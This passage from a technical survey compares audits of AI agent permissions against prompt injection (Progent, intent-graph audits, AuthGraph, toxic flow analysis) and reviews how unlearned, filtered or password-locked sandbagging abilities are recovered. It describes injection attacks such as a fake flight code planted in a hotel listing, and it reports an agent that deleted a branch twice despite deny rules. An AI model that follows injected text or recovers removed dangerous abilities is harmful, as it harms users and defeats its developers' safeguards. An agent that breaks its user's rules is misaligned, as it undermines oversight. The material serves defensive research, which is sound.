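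With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo test and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB test. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. However, these runs approved every expansion of permissions automatically, to imitate a careless user. The approval requirement therefore gave no protection, and the low rates reflect how well the model wrote the rules. When a careful person reviewed the rules instead, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

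The guarantee also covers only calls, not their effects. In the publishing example, even if the rule that lets the agent write to its notes folder never widens, the nightly job still publishes whatever the agent puts there. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which seems to assess an earlier version of Progent, argues that the guarantees also depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write. Having a model write the policies saves labour, but the guarantees still depend on the policies being correct and complete.

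When evaluating Progent, Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but real hotel. Progent also doesn't address attacks that change only what the agent says. Three kinds of attack designed specifically against Progent raised the attack success rate only slightly.

### The price in false alarms

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) measures how often checking tool calls as they are made interrupts ordinary work. A language model writes one plan per task, using only the user's request and the tool list, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written. The plan is a graph of goals, each listing the allowed tools, conditions on their arguments, and any goals that must come first. Ordinary code then compares every call with the plan. Making the plan takes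 about 3.6 seconds, and each comparison about 5.7 microseconds.

Shavit tested the audit on recorded AgentDojo runs of an older model, GPT-4o, covering 76 tasks that he had not used during development.

| What the audit checks | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.7% | None |
| Tools | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and order | 8.1% | 28.5% |
| Tools and arguments | 5.5% | 32.9% |
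| Tools, arguments and order | 3.3% | 40.4% |

A plain list of tools provides most of the protection. The plans named an average of about four of the 11 to 28 available tools. At least 15% of ordinary tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out, and later checks on arguments or order cannot recover those tasks.

Shavit reduced false alarms by exempting tools that only read the user's own data, since an attacker gains little until the agent writes or sends something. With that exemption and no check on order, the audit blocked 8.8% of ordinary tasks and flagged 25.4%, while 4.3% of attacks still reached their harmful step. A second language model then reviewed the flagged calls in about 3.6 seconds each. It cleared a quarter of the remaining false alarms and none of the 226 harmful calls.

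These figures come from replaying old runs, which can't show what an agent would have done after a block. Shavit assumes the agent would not have found another route, but an operator who has disabled an action needs to know whether it would. He also tried a live test with a newer model, GPT-5.2, but the undefended agent did not follow the hidden instructions in any of the 20 runs, so there was nothing for the audit to prevent. He tested no attacks designed to get past the audit.

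### Where an argument came from

An agent can call the right tool with an argument that looks right but came from the wrong source. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel. A hotel listing contains a fake flight code, and the agent tries to book it. The paper's system, AuthGraph, draws one graph of what the task should involve and another of what the agent did. In the first graph, flight codes must come from the flight search. AuthGraph doesn't find the code in the search results, so it blocks the booking. Without this source check, the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo rose from 1% to 18%.

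They also compared AuthGraph with other defences on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer test with open-ended tasks. The tool filter in the table uses a model to choose the tools before the agent starts. CaMeL controls how untrusted data can influence an agent's calls. All the figures are for GPT-4o, and the last column shows running time on AgentDojo relative to an undefended agent.

| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks succeed | AgentDojo: tasks done | AgentDyn: attacks succeed | AgentDyn: tasks done | Time |
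|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 79% | 39% | 53% | 1.00× |
| Tool filter | 6% | 66% | 8% | 5% | 1.32× |
| Progent | 2% | 76% | 2% | 7% | 1.61× |
| CaMeL | 0% | 53% | 0% | 0% | 9.21× |
| AuthGraph | 1% | 76% | 2% | 51% | 1.87× |

Progent and the tool filter do well on AgentDojo but complete almost none of AgentDyn's tasks. Their low attack rates on AgentDyn are weak evidence that they are secure, because a defence that stops nearly all work will also stop nearly all attacks. AuthGraph keeps most of its usefulness because it can extend its plan after reading new information, though only with tools that the original plan listed for that purpose. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, however, it reduced the share of AgentDyn tasks completed from 50% to 37%. It also uses about four times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers charge for) as an undefended agent. AuthGraph's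 designers ran the comparison themselves.

Wang and colleagues excluded attacks that corrupt the proper source, such as the flight search itself. They also excluded attacks that affect only text, and cases where the user has told the agent to do whatever an email says. AuthGraph handles one agent at a time.

None of these tests includes a sneak path. Each starts with an attacker's text and ends with a call the user never wanted. But the nightly job runs after a call the user may well have wanted, with no attacker needed.

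### Scanning tools and records

Toxic flow analysis resembles a sneak-path search more closely than any of the call-time checks do. Invariant Labs (2025), a research group within the security company Snyk, introduced it as part of a scanner for agents' tools. Before an agent has run, the scanner can graph the sequences in which the agent could use its tools and look for those that could cause harm.

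The best-known pattern combines a tool that brings in untrusted text, a tool that reads private data, and a "public sink", which is a tool that can send information where an attacker could read it. Invariant Labs notes that a single tool may do all three. Another pattern combines untrusted text with the ability to do permanent damage.

Snyk says its scanner finds agents' configuration files, connects to their tool servers and collects the tool descriptions. The scanner may have to start a server to get its descriptions, so Snyk advises scanning unfamiliar servers in a sandbox. In an earlier version that Snyk described, AI classifiers then labeled tools as destructive, sensitive or public. If a classifier mislabels a tool, the scan can miss every pattern that includes it.

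Invariant Labs published no detection or false-alarm rates when it announced toxic flow analysis. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2026) calls the method a primary technique for finding unsafe data paths but rates it "Assess", the consultancy's label for ideas worth exploring.

Agent-BOM, the audit graph that combines an agent's parts with a record of its runs, is more useful after an incident. Li and colleagues built these graphs from live runs of OpenClaw and tested them on four staged attacks, which together covered all ten risks on a list from OWASP, a software security organisation. The researchers could reconstruct each attack from the graphs. Tests on staged attacks can't show how often Agent-BOM's rules would flag ordinary work. Li and colleagues also assume that nobody has tampered with the records, and they don't offer Agent-BOM as a replacement for access controls or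 sandboxes.

### Following accounts and roles

Identity path analysers come from network and cloud security. They identify who can reach a resource, including through other accounts, so of the commercial tools they come closest to capturing Miller's distinction between permission and authority.

IAM Access Analyzer, Amazon's tool for its own cloud, translates access policies into logic and checks whether anyone outside the customer's company could use a resource such as a storage bucket. Because the check covers every request the policies could allow, a finding of no outside access amounts to a proof that those policies allow none. The tool can also check whether a new version of a policy allows anything the old one didn't, as Progent's solver does.

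PMapper, an open-source tool from the security firm NCC Group, represents the users and roles in an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account as nodes in a graph. An edge means that one can act as another, for instance by starting a program that runs under the other's role. A user who can't read a database directly may still be able to read it by starting a program whose role can, and PMapper reports such routes.

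BloodHound, from the security firm SpecterOps, finds similar chains in Microsoft's directory systems, where they often pass through group memberships and shared computers. In 2025, SpecterOps added OpenGraph, a feature that lets users import nodes and edges from any other system.

These tools read the settings that services enforce, and they can handle far more accounts than a person could check. But they represent accounts rather than agents, so if five agents share a service account, the tools show one node with one set of permissions. They also leave out messages between agents and files that one program writes and another reads, unless someone adds these by hand, since neither lets one account act as another.

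### Reviews by people

In a periodic access review, managers or system owners go through a list of accounts every few months and decide which permissions each should keep. They can consider why an agent has a permission, which no configuration file records. But these reviews are slow to catch problems and hard to scale. With quarterly reviews, an unnecessary permission granted at a random time lasts more than six weeks on average before a reviewer sees it.

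Reviewers also need a complete list of agents and a person responsible for each one. In a January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 82% of enterprises had unknown agents in their systems. Token Security, which sells tools for finding and controlling agents, paid for the survey. The Cloud Security Alliance also reported that only 15% of organisations could name an owner for more than three-quarters of their agents.

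In October 2026, Illumio, which sells software for dividing networks into isolated segments, published a larger survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 70% of respondents had given AI control of some of the decisions and actions that needed a person's sign-off a year earlier. While 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data, only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes.

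Illumio's survey suggests that many companies favor restricting AI access but haven't acted on it, though Illumio has a commercial interest in persuading them to do so. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, 69% said that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, but only 25% named a defined list of permitted actions as one of their two main controls.

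Cequence, another vendor, reports a similar gap in its survey, with 94% of enterprises trusting that their agents don't have excess permissions and 33% enforcing this. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) gives the sample as 202 IT and security leaders.

Even the 49% would miss the nightly job in the publishing example, because it is not an agent.

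### Rules that only look active

An audit that reads settings is reliable only if the program enforces them. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) describes a Gemini CLI user who wrote rules against deleting code branches and running other dangerous commands. The program listed 14 deny rules as active, but the agent then deleted a branch twice. A contributor to the project reproduced the fault and found that the program had loaded the rules but did not enforce them for shell commands.

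This is the counterpart of a sneak indication. The listing correctly showed that the rules had loaded, but the user took it to mean that they worked, much as an astronaut might take one lamp to mean that both valves had closed. In another of Yan's cases, a demo mode for screen sharing switched off a user's checking scripts and project permissions for three days while the program's diagnostic reported no problem.

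Yan reconstructed 30 such episodes from public reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI:

| What went wrong | Episodes |
|---|---|
| The control worked as built, but the user couldn't see what it covered or what enforced it | 17 |
| The user relied on a written instruction as if the program enforced it | 5 |
| The user didn't know that the agent or tool could do something | 5 |
| The user understood the control correctly, and it failed | 3 |

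The 17 cases in the top row most resemble sneak faults, because nothing had broken. No report describes a user noticing the problem before the action began, and in 16 episodes the user noticed only after damage had occurred. In three episodes, the same confusion stopped agents from carrying out actions that their users had clearly authorised, in some cases because a hidden setting overrode the visible one.

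Yan chose well-documented cases from 1,161 candidate reports and classified them alone, so the counts don't show how common each problem is. But even one confirmed case shows that a permission graph copied from a program's own listing can be wrong. A scan or a sneak-path search would have recorded 14 working guards. To find this fault, the operator can test each important rule in an isolated copy of the deployment by attempting one harmless call that the rule should deny. A call-time check with its own enforcement doesn't rely on the listing, but every call has to pass through it. Progent's simplest installation, a proxy between the agent and outside tools, doesn't cover tools built into the agent.

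### Which audits would catch the three routes

Suppose a user asks the drafting agent to improve draft 12 and keep notes on the changes. A call-time check's plan would probably cover reading the draft and writing notes. It would not include exporting the draft, creating a share link or messaging the editor, so the check would block both routes that use those actions. The check would allow the notes-folder route because the task requires the same call to write notes.

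The result changes if the user also asks for the editor's opinion, because the message to the editor then becomes part of the plan. An audit attached to the editor might not help, because it would treat the agent's request as the task, and a request to publish draft 12 justifies a call to the publish tool. Shavit found a similar weakness when he simulated one person taking over another's session. The audit did no better than chance because the newcomer's requests defined new tasks. Progent can avoid this by placing a single policy around a group of agents. The user's original request didn't include publishing, so that policy would block the editor's call if the editor belongs to the group.

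Toxic flow analysis would probably classify the share-link tool as a public sink and the draft as private data. It would warn about the share link only if the agent could also read untrusted text, such as web search results. It would probably not label a private notes folder or a message to a colleague's agent as public. Agent-BOM could reconstruct the editor and share-link routes once someone had used them, but its record of the notes-folder route would end when the agent wrote to the folder.

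PMapper would find none of the three routes, because the agent never acts as another account. BloodHound could find all three if someone imported the folder, the job, the editor and the share links through OpenGraph. But a standard path query follows one edge at a time, so it could report false routes unless the analyst wrote each rule's other preconditions into the query.

A human reviewer might well ask why a drafting agent can create public links. But the editor's permission to publish would look normal, since publishing is part of its role, and the nightly job might not be on the reviewer's list.

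| Audit | Notes folder | Editor | Share link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-time check | No, if the task calls for notes | If the task doesn't involve the editor, or one policy covers both agents | If the task doesn't involve sharing |
| Toxic flow analysis | No | No | If the agent also reads untrusted text |
| Agent-BOM | No | Afterwards | Afterwards |
| PMapper | No | No | No |
| BloodHound with OpenGraph | If someone adds the edges | If someone adds the edges | If someone adds the edges |
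| Periodic review | Unlikely | Unlikely | Quite possibly |
| Sneak-path search | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row makes the sneak-path search look more effective than it is, because the example starts with all seven facts already written down. An analyst who did not know about the nightly job would miss that route too.

### Strengths and weaknesses compared

| | Call-time checks | Offline scans | Identity path analysers | Periodic reviews | Sneak-path search |
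|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Composition** | Partly, if the check tracks data between calls | Known combinations only | Chains of accounts and roles | Rarely | Every combination that the rules describe |
| **Delegation** | Only if one policy covers all the agents | Agent-BOM records it | Only where one account can act as another | One account at a time | Yes, assuming that subagents comply |
| **Environment changes** | The agent's own calls only | What the records contain | Changes to access policies | Whatever has changed by the next review | Yes, if the graph includes jobs and settings |
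| **Proof of absence** | For unapproved calls, not for effects | No | For access under the policies it reads | No | For every route in the model |
| **Upkeep** | Low: a model writes a policy for each task | Rescan after changes | Mostly automatic | Staff time at every review | High: facts and rules need updating after changes |
| **Need for past faults** | Little | High | Some: known ways to take over an account | Little | None for the closure, high for the clues |

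Call-time checks are better than permission graphs at judging what a particular call is for, because a graph normally treats all calls to one tool alike. If an agent may pay invoices, the closure will include a payment to an impostor, and the obvious cut is to remove the payment tool, which makes the agent useless. A call-time check can instead compare the payee with the supplier the user named, or verify that the account number came from the company's own records. It can also withdraw the payment tool during any task unrelated to invoices. An effect-scoped rule would still need this kind of judgement whenever the same effect is sometimes wanted and sometimes not.

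Existing audits are also easier to keep up to date. Identity path analysers collect permissions automatically from the services that enforce them, but someone has to find and record most of the facts about agents' messages, shared folders and scheduled jobs.

An operator can use a sneak-path search to configure a call-time check. Progent supports handwritten generic policies that apply to every task. A rule generated for one task can't allow what a generic policy forbids, so an operator can write a cut as a generic policy and leave the details of each task to the model. For example, if no policy allows outsiders to open share links, a persuasive email can't get the model to allow it.

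Progent's solver could also reduce the number of searches. In a model where permissions only add possibilities, removing one can't create a new route. So if the permission graph included Progent's policies, an operator would need to repeat the search after a policy update only if the update expanded the policy, which would have been 6% of the updates in the AgentDojo runs. A new nightly job would still require a new search, because it wouldn't show up as a policy update.

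## Recovery of abilities removed from the model

None of these audits covers what the model knows, although operators sometimes rely on its ignorance. Suppose the website in the publishing example also has an old upload folder, and a program publishes any file there that follows an obscure in-house format. The drafting agent can write to the folder, but the operator leaves that permission in place because the model never learned the format. The model's ignorance is then the only barrier to publishing a draft this way, and a manual on the company wiki would be enough to remove it.

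Developers usually remove abilities from a model for serious reasons, such as preventing it from helping with weapons or hacking. Researchers have measured how much of a removed ability can be recovered and what access to the model this requires. Their results affect how an analyst should represent a model's inability to do something in a permission graph.

### Removal and suppression

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold what the model has learned. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) separates two goals that people often confuse: removing information from the weights and suppressing it in the model's output. Suppressed information is still in the weights, so someone can undo the suppression without teaching the model anything new.

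Developers have three main ways to take an ability out of a model.

| Method | What developers do | What would count as removal | What suppression would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Train a finished model to do badly on a subject | The weights no longer depend on the facts | The facts are still there, but the model doesn't give them |
| Data filtering | Leave material on the subject out of the training data | Nothing in the remaining data teaches the ability, even indirectly | Not the main risk, which is that the filter misses something |
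| Training to withhold | Train the model to do badly unless some condition holds | Nothing, because the ability stays by design | The normal result |

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal exactly. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a world in which it dates from 1949, and in which developers train a model and then make it unlearn the date. If unlearning really removes the date, the final weights should not differ predictably between the two worlds. With Y for the correct answer, θ for the weights after training and U for the unlearning process, the condition is

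I(U(θ); Y) = 0

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. When it is zero, someone with full access to the weights can learn nothing from them about which year is correct. The definition works only for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their method doesn't cover skills such as coding, which are hard to divide into independent facts.

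### Facts that unlearning left behind

Deeb and Roger couldn't measure mutual information directly, so they tested whether retraining a model on some unlearned facts would bring back others. In each test, they had a model unlearn a set of facts, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. They then retrained it on 628 of those facts and tested it on 157 others. The year of one event gives almost no information about the year of another, so any large improvement on the 157 had to come from information still in the weights.

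They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, and calculated a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts the model learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88% with every method. Letting the unlearning do more damage to the model's other knowledge didn't help much.

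The figure slightly overstates recovery because the questions were multiple choice. With four options, a model that knows nothing would still get about 25% right by guessing. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%. That is 81% of the original's advantage over guessing, so most of the knowledge would still have been recovered.

The exception was a set of random birthdays that the researchers had added to the model by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). Two of the three methods kept the recovery rate for these below 35%, which isn't far above guessing. Tests that add facts and then remove them can therefore make an unlearning method look much better than it would be on knowledge from the original training.

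*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) recommends tampering with a model's weights or internal activity before deployment to find out what it can still do. The paper reports that tampering could easily undo even defences designed to resist it. Che and colleagues also released 64 models so that others could study why some removals last longer. Prompting alone is a weaker test, because failed prompts show only that those particular prompts don't work.

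More recent work has improved on these results without overturning them. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) presents a method that keeps accuracy on cybersecurity questions markedly lower after retraining. It alters the less prominent parts of the model's internal representations, which retraining tends not to change. But a survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), endorses an earlier finding that unlearning is about as fragile as training models to refuse requests, because both mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) adds that standard tests can miss damage to safe expert knowledge close to the forbidden subject.

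### Abilities that models withhold

To study hidden abilities, researchers need models that are known to have them. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) built such models by training them to imitate a strong model's answers when a problem came with the password, and a weak model's answers when the password was missing or wrong. Most of the weak examples contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so that the model would learn to respond to the correct password and not to any odd sentence.

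Password-locked models can appear incapable in an ordinary test, but they have the ability by construction. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) closed 94% to 101% of the gap between withheld and honest performance in eleven such models, matching fine-tuning. Their method intervenes in the model's internal activity. They describe the lock as a gate with a threshold, where performance stays low until an internal signal comes close to its level in an honest model.

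The block on the model's knowledge depended on how the developers had trained it to withhold that knowledge, not on the subject matter. An intervention that Le and colleagues developed using school science questions also restored hazardous knowledge. However, withholding through prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) each left a different internal signature, so undoing one may not undo the others.

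All of this requires access to the model's internals. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) says the same of its own techniques, and notes that anyone with such access could already use fine-tuning. The password, however, is ordinary text, so anyone who knows it can unlock the ability by including it in the model's input. A document that happens to contain the password can also unlock the ability if the model reads it.

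### Leaving the material out

An ability that a model never learns doesn't need to be suppressed. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on biology that could have dangerous uses. Their stricter filter discarded every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training data. In a gentler version, a classifier reviewed some of these documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

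The researchers measured knowledge with a public test whose questions stand in for more dangerous material. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so they removed many of the questions that a model could answer without knowing any biology. On a version that scored each answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

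The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times what defences added after training could withstand. This is the best evidence in this field that removal can last, but it concerns factual knowledge in fairly small models, and the researchers caution that their test doesn't directly measure the ability to do harm.

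Filtering training data may work better in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents and found that the effect grew with model size, up to 1.8 billion parameters. They also expect that a developer could put the missing material back fairly efficiently, while an outsider would need a lot of compute to do so. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) uses the compute needed to restore a missing ability as its main measure, and describes an experiment that compares this amount across models of different sizes.

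Some developers want to be able to restore a removed ability. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a way to train one model with separate modules for sensitive subjects, which gives the equivalent of many filtered models from one training run. A provider could include a module for trusted users and leave it out for everyone else, so the safety of the arrangement depends on who controls that choice.

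A document about ordinary medicine may also teach something relevant to weapons, so a stricter filter removes more of the forbidden material but discards more useful knowledge with it. *DETER* (2026) proposes to avoid this tradeoff by keeping the documents and alternating ordinary training with steps that suppress the unwanted ability.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot tried filtering on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training material and reinforcement learning environments, but kept general coding skills. Moonshot planned to publish the weights, so it couldn't count on monitoring users or withdrawing the model later.

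Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still scored 47.7 points higher than its predecessor. Without the removal, K3.1 Pro scored 57.2 points higher, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the improvement.

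One reason may be that the model began with everything K3 already knew. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with a great deal of additional training. The bigger reason is probably that hacking draws heavily on programming, using tools and working through long problems, all of which Moonshot wanted to improve. A fact about a particular virus may appear in a few thousand documents that a filter can find, but the general ability to understand someone else's code doesn't come from any comparable set of documents.

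Nobody retrained the model or gave it anything back, so this is not a case of recovery. The abilities Moonshot kept could do most of what it had tried to remove, much as an agent's remaining tools can substitute for a missing one. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives outside evidence of how much ability remained. On three new simulated networks, the released model did about as well as a leading closed model from June 2026, though neither completed the hardest network.

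An operator should therefore be careful with a supplier's claim to have removed a skill. The supplier may only have removed some training data, which made the skill slightly worse.

### Supplying the missing knowledge from outside

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that even after information is perfectly removed from a model's weights, the model can behave as if it knows that information once it appears in the conversation. They conclude that developers also need to filter content while the model is in use.

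O'Brien and colleagues tested this on their filtered models with 1,000 questions about biology papers. The models did well when given a paper's abstract. They lacked the facts but still had the general ability to read a passage and answer questions about it.

In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) took models that had unlearned facts about famous people or the Harry Potter books and gave them ordinary agent tools, including search and document retrieval. A higher score in the table means more of the supposedly forgotten information appeared in the answers.

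| Model and tools | Famous people, Qwen-3-4B | Harry Potter, Qwen-3-4B | Harry Potter, Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no tools | 57.7 | 37.9 | 17.7 |
| Unlearned, no tools | 44.6 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Original, with tools | 74.6 | 43.3 | 34.9 |
| Unlearned, with tools | 68.6 | 29.8 | 32.9 |
| Unlearned and trained not to look the facts up, with tools | 47.5 | 15.8 | 22.4 |

The second and fourth rows describe the same weights. In two of the three columns, the unlearned model with tools scored higher than the original model without them. "Recovery" is slightly misleading here, because the tools supplied facts the original model may never have known.

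Unlearning also generally made the models use tools more often on questions about the forgotten subjects. Removing an ability from the weights may therefore make a model use a route through tools more often. The extra training in the last row reduced both tool use and scores, but in every column the score stayed above that of the unlearned model without tools. Chen and colleagues suggest combining this training with access controls on the tools.

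O'Brien and colleagues note that search adds little danger when people could use the same search engine without the model. This is a reasonable point about misuse by people, but it does little to reassure an operator. In the upload example, the operator worries that the agent itself will learn the file format, since it has a draft and permission to write to the folder.

### Drawing a removed ability as a switch

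It is safer to represent a removed ability in the graph as off but recoverable, and to list everything that could turn it back on, than to leave out every step that requires it. An agent may be able to make up for a missing ability with one permitted call, whereas a removed tool stays missing until someone restores it.

In the upload example, let K mean that the agent can produce the required format. Then

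K = W ∨ D ∨ T ∨ M

W means that the model's weights contain the ability, D that the agent can read a document explaining it, T that a tool can do the conversion, and M that the agent can ask another model that knows how. Unlearning and filtering affect only W. The draft can become public if

R ∧ F ∧ K

where R is the agent's access to the draft and F is its permission to write to the upload folder. To block this route by making K false, the operator has to remove the manual, every suitable tool and every suitable model, and then keep them all out of reach. Removing F takes one change to a permission, and it works whatever the model knows. The model's ignorance is useful as an extra layer, but a poor substitute for a cut.

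In the first search, the analyst treats every switch as closed, including this one, which means assuming that the model has the ability. If the forbidden effect is still unreachable, the analyst doesn't need to investigate what the model knows. If the effect is reachable only through K, the analyst then looks for anything that could close the switch.

What could close it depends on access.

| What could restore the ability | Access required | Does it change the weights? |
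|---|---|---|
| A document that explains it | A tool for searching or reading | No |
| A tool that does the work | Permission to call it | No |
| Another model that has it | Permission to send that model a request | No |
| A password or a different prompt | A way to put text in the conversation | No |
| Intervention in the model's internal activity | Control of the program that runs the model | No |
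| Further training | The weights, or a service that can train them | Yes |

A deployed agent may well have the access listed in the first four rows. The last two normally require access to the weights, so for a hosted model they are mostly the provider's concern. The operator of a downloadable model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro also has the weights, so the analyst should check whether the agent can alter the model files or start a training job.

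Retraining can also restore a removed ability by accident. Companies often fine-tune models on their own documents, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports that training on harmless, unrelated tasks can undo unlearning. A monthly job that updates a model with the company's latest reports could therefore have this effect. The job belongs in the graph as a rule that may make W true, unless the supplier can show that the removal survives this kind of training.

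A provider may also restore a removed ability deliberately. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of sensitive knowledge only when it works for trusted users. The analyst would draw that access as a guarded edge and check whether an agent working for an untrusted user could reach the database, perhaps through a subagent.

### Why one recovery rate doesn't predict another

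*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that fine-tuning produces a different model from the one the operator tested. It reports that changing only the prompt still brought back some supposedly forgotten knowledge. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) similarly distinguishes relearning within a conversation from relearning by fine-tuning. A route through tools leaves the weights unchanged and brings in the knowledge from outside the model.

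These differences matter in practice, because O'Brien and colleagues found that a model can resist one kind of recovery but not the other. Besides filtering, they tested circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of text on a chosen subject.

| Defence | Further training on the subject | A passage containing the answer | Training and a passage together |
|---|---|---|---|
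| Filtering | Resists | Fails | Fails |
| Circuit breaking | Fails much sooner | Resists | Fails |
| Filtering and circuit breaking | Resists | Resists | Fails |

Filtering withstands retraining better than circuit breaking, but it does nothing to stop an agent from using what it reads. Circuit breaking is better at preventing this, but it quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on unrelated text from Wikipedia. Fine-tuning did not change how little the filtered models knew about the subject.

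Scores without tools are also a poor guide to scores with them. Chen and colleagues compared four unlearning methods on questions about famous people. The two methods with the lowest scores without tools had the highest scores with them, so an operator who chose the model with the lowest score without tools would have picked one of the two that did worst at withholding answers once tools were available. Four methods are too few to establish a pattern, and some of the differences were small.

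So the numbers from retraining experiments don't belong in a permission graph. Deeb and Roger's 88% doesn't measure the chance that an agent will find a manual, and an agent whose model resists 10,000 steps of retraining can still read an available manual without delay. Retraining takes measurable amounts of data and computing, whereas reading a document may take a single call. The closure shows whether that call is available, without any estimate of how well the weights resist retraining.

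The retraining experiments support the more general point that a failed request doesn't prove an ability is gone. Analysts also need to test combinations of attacks, since filtering with circuit breaking resisted retraining and supplied passages separately but not together. In the graph, circuit breaking is a guard on the edge from the document to the model, and retraining can remove that guard.

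Deeb and Roger compared the unlearned model with the original after giving both the same retraining. An operator can make a similar comparison with tools by running a harmless version of the task on the restricted model and an unrestricted one, with identical tools in an isolated copy of the deployment. If the two models do about equally well, removing the ability has added little protection in that deployment, and the operator needs to cut the route somewhere else. In Chen and colleagues' three tests, the unlearned models with tools reached 92%, 69% and 94% of the original models' scores with the same tools.
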